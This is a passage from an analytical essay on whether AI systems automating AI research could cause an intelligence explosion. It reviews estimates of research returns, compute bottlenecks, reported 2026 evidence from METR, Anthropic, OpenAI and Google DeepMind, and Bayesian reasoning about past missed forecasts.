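Now suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. If a better program needs half as much computing power to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to the quality of the software, rather than being set by births and budgets.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times the output of AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the research equation, r equals a / (1 − p). If S is the level of software and b is 1 − p, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(b(r − 1)). Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of the software adds more research capacity than the next doubling requires. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

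Small differences in r add up. Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time from one doubling to the next | 15% longer | None | 13% shorter |
| Fifth doubling | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 20.9 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Time for all ten | About 10 years | 5 years | Just under 3 years |

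At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months. Von Foerster's equation has the same problem, and is the special case in which b(r − 1) equals 1. The calculation is useful for the first several doublings, if r holds steady that long, but the 46 months is not a forecast of when software will become infinitely good. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence, chips can only run so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1 because software cannot improve for ever. Economists have also tested the equation only on growth of a few per cent a year.

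Chan and colleagues work through a faster case. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a = 1.40 and 1 − p = 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

The paper's value for a is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although the paper lists duplicated effort as a reason to expect the opposite. If a were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds, but the timing depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

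The first AI workforce might also be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that an expert-level AI system would need no more computing power than today's systems. A sudden jump in L could speed up research considerably even if r were below 1, but progress would then slow again.

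### How large is r?

Nobody has measured r with AI systems doing all the research. Researchers instead estimate it by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also lists earlier figures from Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs and from Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision.

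| Estimate | Software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
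| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The estimates are not independent, since Davidson worked on two of them and two cover computer vision.

Each method also has faults that could make the answer too high or too low. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements only help on very large systems, so part of the measured gain may be due to the added computing power. Chan and colleagues think this makes the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

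Tadepalli's estimate addresses one of these faults. Most earlier estimates measure the fall in computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run the model. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Combined with three estimates based on training, this implies that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year, and comparing the two rates gives r = 1.07.

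That is too close to 1 to be conclusive. The sources for efficiency alone differ by a factor of ten, and the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff data go back to late 2022. The method also assumes software improved at a steady rate. If progress was still speeding up in response to the hiring boom after ChatGPT, the calculation understates r.

### Compilers and chip-design tools

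Compilers, like chip-design tools, are a case of computers helping to build better computers. A compiler turns a programmer's instructions into code that a machine can run, and programmers use existing compilers to write better ones. This loop did not lead to runaway progress either, so a sceptic may reasonably ask why AI should be different.

A compiler makes programmers more productive, but it can't come up with the next improvement, so the number of people who can do that still limits progress. Economists' estimates of p already reflect decades of help from such tools, and research still got harder. AI systems that could do all of the research would also increase L, the workforce in the research equation. The workforce would then grow as the technology improved, as it did when more food meant more people, but without the wait for children to grow up.

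AI that replaces researchers is therefore a relevant difference in principle, which past forecasters could only imagine, but it doesn't yet exist in practice if AI systems still need people for important parts of the work. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instantaneous and the rest stay as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. An AI system that does 90% of a researcher's job may thus give a large boost that doesn't keep growing, as an extremely good compiler would.

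### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping chips improving at their usual rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

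He is right about that, but r already includes this effect. Ideas can get steadily harder to find while r stays above 1, provided the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. His chip example illustrates this. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors.

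If AI software had returns like that, and each doubling of its quality doubled the number of AI researchers, progress would accelerate sharply. But the comparison overstates the likely acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that such figures measure all research spending, including equipment, and that r would be lower if only the number of researchers grew. The drug figures are evidence against acceleration, since drug research grew much more expensive without speeding up. However, neither industry's products could ever enlarge its workforce.

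Thorstad has a better argument about how long the process could last. A modest rise in difficulty becomes a very large one after many rounds of improvement, and technologies also run into physical limits. He notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. AI researchers could not remove those limits, and software must have limits too. Such limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but we can't tell from their existence alone whether it would end near human ability or far beyond it. Thorstad himself is arguing against a very large explosion, in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

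He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. Transistor counts on the best chips have grown about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers are 33 million times as intelligent.

The chess and Go ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. The difficulty of measuring intelligence is a more serious problem, and it affects both sides of the argument. Most models of an intelligence explosion include the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence, and Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, might achieve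 very little. But a few systems with much better judgment than any person might achieve more than millions of ordinary ones.

### Tasks that stay human

Full automation may not be necessary. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some research tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks fast enough. For this to happen, AI systems must become efficient enough that the same chips can run a rapidly growing workforce (the r of 1.07), and they must take over new kinds of task fast enough that the remaining human work does not delay everything else.

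Neither improvement can make up for the other. If AI systems only get cheaper to run, the tasks people still do become the bottleneck, as in Thorstad's example of the slow tenth. If they only learn new tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work.

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete about half the time. Combining the trend in these horizons with the lengths of 96 test tasks suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty in all the figures. Tasks moved to AI fast enough in 85% of them and AI systems became cheaper fast enough in 56%, but both happened in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends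 on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The 85% seems too optimistic. It rests on the assumptions that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, and that short software tasks are a good guide to how the rest of research divides up. Choosing which question to study differs from fixing a bug in more than length. If a few such tasks resist automation for reasons unrelated to their length, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon kept rising. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems might choose research directions much better than any person does, which would favour an explosion.

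### Computing power and experiments

The most serious objection is that AI research requires chips as well as researchers, because developers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers might design more informative tests or abandon bad ideas sooner, and so need fewer chips for each discovery. Economists would then call thinking and experiments substitutes. But each discovery may need a certain amount of testing no matter how clever the researcher is, which would make them complements.

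Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether computing power and researchers are substitutes or complements in AI research. They fitted two models to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two inputs are substitutes in the basic model but complements in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the most advanced AI systems. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

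Small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that developers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and that further research might improve those predictions. But some methods work well only at large scale, and small tests would miss them. More efficient software lets researchers run the same experiment with less compute, but it also makes the leading models larger in effect, so experiments may have to grow to keep up.

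Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and the rest on people. If that split reflects how much each contributes to progress, and if researchers can partly substitute for chips, then doubling only the researchers has a third of the effect of doubling both. That divides all their estimates of r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63 and the estimate for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Both are now below 1, so progress would slow down with each doubling instead of speeding up.

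This correction is the best reason to doubt that software alone could set off an explosion, but it is rough. Spending shares reflect what is worth buying at today's prices, when skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, so they may be a poor guide to a world with millions of cheap AI researchers. Tadepalli's estimate does not help, because it includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the power their experiments would use.

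A bottleneck could also allow a large burst of progress before it stopped the acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which computing power and research labour are mild complements. In that example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Progress could not accelerate beyond that limit, but a year's worth of progress at the present rate would then take about 12 days.

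Other delays do not depend on the number of chips. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a faster workforce cannot use a model until it is finished. Developers can improve an existing model in the meantime, but nobody knows by how much. Training data may also run short, although AI systems can generate their own practice material in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

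Ho and Whitfill think old data have little more to offer on these questions and that people should run experiments instead. For example, a company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Researchers could also measure how often improvements that work on small models work on large ones. Testing those improvements at full scale would take enough chips to train a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

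## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

I. J. Good, Vinge and the young Yudkowsky could not observe AI systems doing research. By autumn 2026 the leading AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research AI systems do, and METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether research there had become faster. Such figures bear on four separate claims, which people often treat as one.

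| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why the next claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code | The share of a company's code that AI systems wrote | Writing code may not be what holds research up |
| AI completes research tasks | Success on real tasks without human help | People may still have to choose the questions, and experiments may wait for chips |
| Overall progress is faster | New models improve at a higher rate than before | The gain may be a single jump, or come from more staff and chips |
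| The speed-up feeds further speed-up | Better models bring larger speed-ups, after allowing for staff and chips | |

Only the last claim describes the loop in an intelligence explosion.

### Counting code

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies. Their share at Anthropic passed 90% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), an article on one of the company's securities filings. Each engineer was also contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

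That does not mean that research became 45 times as fast. Anthropic had earlier reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how much this raised a researcher's total output. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, all of the models gave a gain above twofold. In one simple model of this kind, coding counts for a third of the job, so eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two.

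Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is the weak point, because once code takes almost no effort to write, people will ask for a lot of code they would not have bothered to write themselves.

A controlled experiment would avoid this problem, but METR has found one hard to run. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed AI had made them faster. METR (2026) reported in February that a follow-up had become unreliable because many more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR thought developers were gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

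### Completing research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) has the most detailed published figures on whole tasks. It estimates how often the company's AI agents finish, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

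The October figures varied widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's own summary was that "humans are still central to AI development", as quoted in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

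These are large gains for seven months, but a success rate on separate tasks overstates how much of a whole project AI can do alone. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row and agents finished each one unaided 46% of the time, they would finish the whole project unaided about 2% of the time. In practice people step in and correct them. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

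The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. It would rise if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and fall if they became more ambitious. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which suggests that the agents improved more than the percentages show. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out unclear cases.

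The amount of work agents do has also grown quickly. Until June 2026, the total running time of OpenAI's research agents was below the total working time of its research staff. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, which rose to $2,400 by October. But agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

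Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that the AI system does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result. AI at least collaborated in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

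A company's model rating its own importance is an imperfect measure. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too big to be explained by lenient grading, if the grading was equally lenient in both months. The 26% figure itself is harder to trust, because it depends on how Anthropic divided the work into tasks. Choosing a year's research direction and tidying up a data file might each count as one task.

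METR tests AI models on its own tasks, so its results depend less on what companies choose to disclose. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and were also improving on work that is hard to score.

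In its first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, METR found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the pace on this measure has roughly doubled. But METR already suspected in that paper that the trend had sped up in 2024, when AI systems contributed little to AI research. Something other than feedback therefore probably explains part of the change. The new result also makes the METR researcher's January guess of 24 hours by December look closer than the later guess of over 100, although METR has since changed its tasks and the companies' unreleased models may be well ahead.

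AI systems have done worse when asked for a complete piece of original research. In "shadow evaluations" in 2026, researchers graded two AI attempts at the research questions in their own unpublished papers, and rejected both. Two attempts are a tiny sample, and reviewers reject plenty of human papers. The test is still valuable because nobody could have trained the AI on the answers, and the graders knew from their own recent work how hard the questions were.

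### METR at Anthropic

None of these figures directly shows whether AI itself is improving faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The best such evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

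METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 or 3 times.

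The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the estimates.

| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
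| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it is.

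METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared in spring 2026, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

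Readers cannot check the rest of the case. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. That is believable, since a list of what works would be valuable to a competitor, but the removals leave the public with little besides METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team received a job offer from the company during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

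METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, so the 80% is the least secure of METR's main numbers.

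The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion have a reputation for expecting too much too soon, but Greenblatt, one of the better-informed among them, underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such progress.

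In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the threshold had plausibly been crossed already.

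On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly another forecast, so it adds less to METR's estimate than the headlines suggested.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

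Google DeepMind examined its own record in October and found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

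This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that AI-written code must lead to faster progress. But The News International (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because AI may have become a large part of how the company keeps up its usual pace, much as better design tools helped chip makers keep up theirs. The lab may also have sped up since October. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and senior people at AI companies have reasons to make their latest models sound like the start of a major change.

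Progress has also been uneven across subjects. Epoch AI found that AI began improving faster on three measures around the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. All three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so train the models automatically. Epoch AI found no such speedup on a fourth measure, although it had little earlier data for comparison. METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers well-specified tasks, so research that depends on judgment may have sped up less.

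### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work, and their estimates averaged about 12-fold. METR's 2025 trial gives reason to be cautious about such impressions. But a 12-fold speed-up in their work is compatible with a twofold speed-up in progress, because progress depends on more than researchers.

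Cotra, whose report on biological anchors once placed human-level AI in the 2050s, uses the doubled pace of AI progress to estimate how much software progress has sped up. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If each contributed half of the old rate of progress, and the contribution from computing power hasn't changed, software progress must be three times as fast for the total to double. If software contributed two-thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Because some of the gain may not be due to AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup from AI.

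Software progress depends on both researchers' work and the chips that run their experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the speed through researchers' work alone then takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the nine to about ten because ideas would have become harder to find during a year of faster progress. This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is not strong confirmation, because Cotra made several choices in the calculation by judgment and says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible.

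Chips for experiments could account for much of what Cotra attributes to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to buy them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, borrowed from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. If labour alone grew tenfold, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If computing power grew by the same factor as labour, each would need to grow only about 3.5-fold to produce that speedup. Allowing for growth in computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

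METR's finding about training does not settle this, because it concerns the chips that train models, not those that run experiments. However, Tadepalli starts from what Anthropic would have had an incentive to buy. If the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the extra progress indirectly. The difference matters most for the future, because a company can copy an AI researcher at once but has to wait for someone to make and install more chips.

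OpenAI's September report contains a small sign that chips are scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, computing power for models of that class fell by 59% in the training work the company analysed. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, apparently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

### Does the speed-up feed itself?

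AI could double the pace of progress without causing an intelligence explosion, if the pace then stayed constant. Each calendar year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If faster progress instead sped up research further, so that the speed-up doubled every year, the first year would bring about two years' worth, the second four and the third eight. Either pattern would produce roughly what METR saw at Anthropic, and a single year of noisy data isn't enough to tell them apart.

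The best evidence for the loop is indirect. Anthropic's models have improved, they do a larger share of the company's research, and progress has sped up at about the same time. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Researchers also described early signs of AI systems contributing independently to model training, although METR judged that the systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and even without bottlenecks, the loop would need a source of growing gains to accelerate.

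Cotra argues that a doubled pace of progress would be evidence for the loop if it lasted through 2027 without the company adding staff or chips faster than before. If each further improvement is harder to find, the boost from a fixed amount of AI help would fade. AI systems would then have to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate, so a sustained doubling would show that better AI was yielding more research. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but this forecast depends almost entirely on that assumption.

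The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI systems help build their successors, but that too much is lost to friction for the process to become self-sustaining. Such a feedback loop could be real and still die out. If every gain in research speed leads to a further gain 60% as large, the total levels off at two and a half times the first gain. If each further gain is 110% as large, the gains keep growing. Nobody has measured this percentage with AI systems doing the research, and r is so uncertain for the same reason.

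There is strong evidence that AI writes the code at leading companies and completes many of their well-defined research tasks. Overall progress has probably sped up at Anthropic, but it is less clear that it has elsewhere, and it is unknown whether the speed-up will cause further speed-ups.

### El Louadi's premises a year later

El Louadi's case against an intelligence explosion used evidence up to November 2025, and some of it has aged badly.

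| Premise in 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| There has been no intelligence explosion | Progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast, with people still involved throughout | Yes |
| Attempts at self-improvement level off after a cycle or two | METR found a year of faster progress, but not from AI working alone | Untested for AI that works alone |
| People conceive every major advance in AI design | OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judge ideas, with agents doing little high-level planning | Largely |
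| Progress follows smooth curves without bending upward | AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Probably not |
| Progress is becoming more expensive | The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI rose from about $600 to $2,400 in two months | Yes, for total spending |

The change to the fourth premise matters most. Epoch AI's finding suggests that progress in programming and mathematics had already sped up before he wrote. A new training method can also cause such a speedup, so the finding does not prove him wrong about the loop. But a sceptic can no longer cite smooth curves as evidence that nothing has changed.

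### When might AI do all the research?

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He based this on a trend, and told Axios that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published the following month, gives examples of such trends. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

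Reproducing a paper is much easier than deciding which paper is worth writing, and Clark's company benefits if investors believe him. Still, his forecast held up reasonably well over the next six months, as OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's index both moved in the direction he expected. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first, but OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest for AI to take up a growing share of researchers' time.

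In his November debate with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, twelve years after the date by which Clark thinks it is more likely than not. This is compatible with Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, because someone unsure how large the obstacles are can have a late median and still take an early date seriously.

Clark's forecast is not directly comparable with that 20%, because it could come true without an intelligence explosion. For example, an AI model could train its successor without help, but only after months of waiting for chips, and the successor could be only slightly better.

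## How far should a run of misses move an estimate?

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A credence of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of the claim, which raises a credence of 20% to 33%. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the credence stays the same.

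A missed forecast shows that no intelligence explosion had happened by a certain date and that somebody wrongly expected one. These two facts need separate calculations because the first is evidence about the event and the second is evidence about forecasters.

### No explosion so far

Suppose that in 1965 a reader gives 50% credence to the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen at some point, but thinks that even if the claim is true, there is only a 10% chance of an explosion by 2000. The probability of seeing no explosion by 2000 is then 0.9 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the reader's credence should fall only to 47% when 2000 passes without an explosion.

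The drop is small because the reader thought an explosion by 2000 was unlikely. Good believed that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by then, and he expected an explosion to follow. A reader who agreed with him might have thought that, if an explosion was ever going to happen, there was a 60% chance it would happen by 2000. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.4, and their credence would fall from 50% to 29%.

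The number of people who made forecasts doesn't affect this calculation. If there has been no explosion by December 2026, there was none by 1978, 1994 or 2010 either. Someone who has already accounted for the absence of an explosion through 2026 learns nothing more about the event from another old forecast. Multiplying the odds by 0.9 for each of the seven misses would lower a 50% estimate to 32%, but it would count the same uneventful years repeatedly.

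Scott Alexander does a similar calculation in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, about warnings that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine better arms. He compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2% risk with a theory that the risk is zero. If the two start out equally likely, three deliveries without a nuclear attack reduce credence in the 2% theory from 50% to 48.5%, so they are only weak evidence against it.

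Alexander also describes a doctor who warns a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, ignores similar warnings at 250 mg and 500 mg, decides the doctor is a fraud, then takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each safe dose was evidence about that dose, but the danger kept rising. Alexander contrasts this with a pundit who predicts at every election that the winners will abolish democracy. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so listeners can reasonably stop paying attention.

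Alexander puts AI in the same group as the drug, arguing that AI has to become powerful at some level of technology. That is plausible, but an intelligence explosion is a more specific claim. If research gets harder too quickly, or experiments always need more chips, there may be no level of technology at which progress runs away. That possibility deserves some credence, and each decade without an explosion should raise it a little.

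### Searching an empty desk

The chance that something will ever happen can fall while the chance that it will happen next rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. After someone searches four drawers without finding it, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17% because fewer drawers are left.

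The same arithmetic works for decades. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave a 60% credence to an intelligence explosion within a hundred years, spread evenly over the ten decades, and 40% to its not happening in that time. Each decade started with 6%. Six decades then passed without an explosion, which ruled out 36 of the original 100 percentage points. Of the 64 that remain, 24 belong to the last four decades:

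chance of an explosion in the last four decades = 24 / 64 = 37.5%

chance of an explosion in the next decade = 6 / 64 = 9.4%

The total probability has fallen from 60% to 37.5%, while the probability for the next decade has risen from 6% to 9.4%. A sceptic can correctly cite the fall and a believer the rise, without either refuting the other.

People find it hard to see that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next step rises. Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students versions of the letter problem and a similar one about waiting for a late bus. Only 12 recognized both changes, and nobody who had to give numbers got them all right. Many thought the original probability could not change, including one who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

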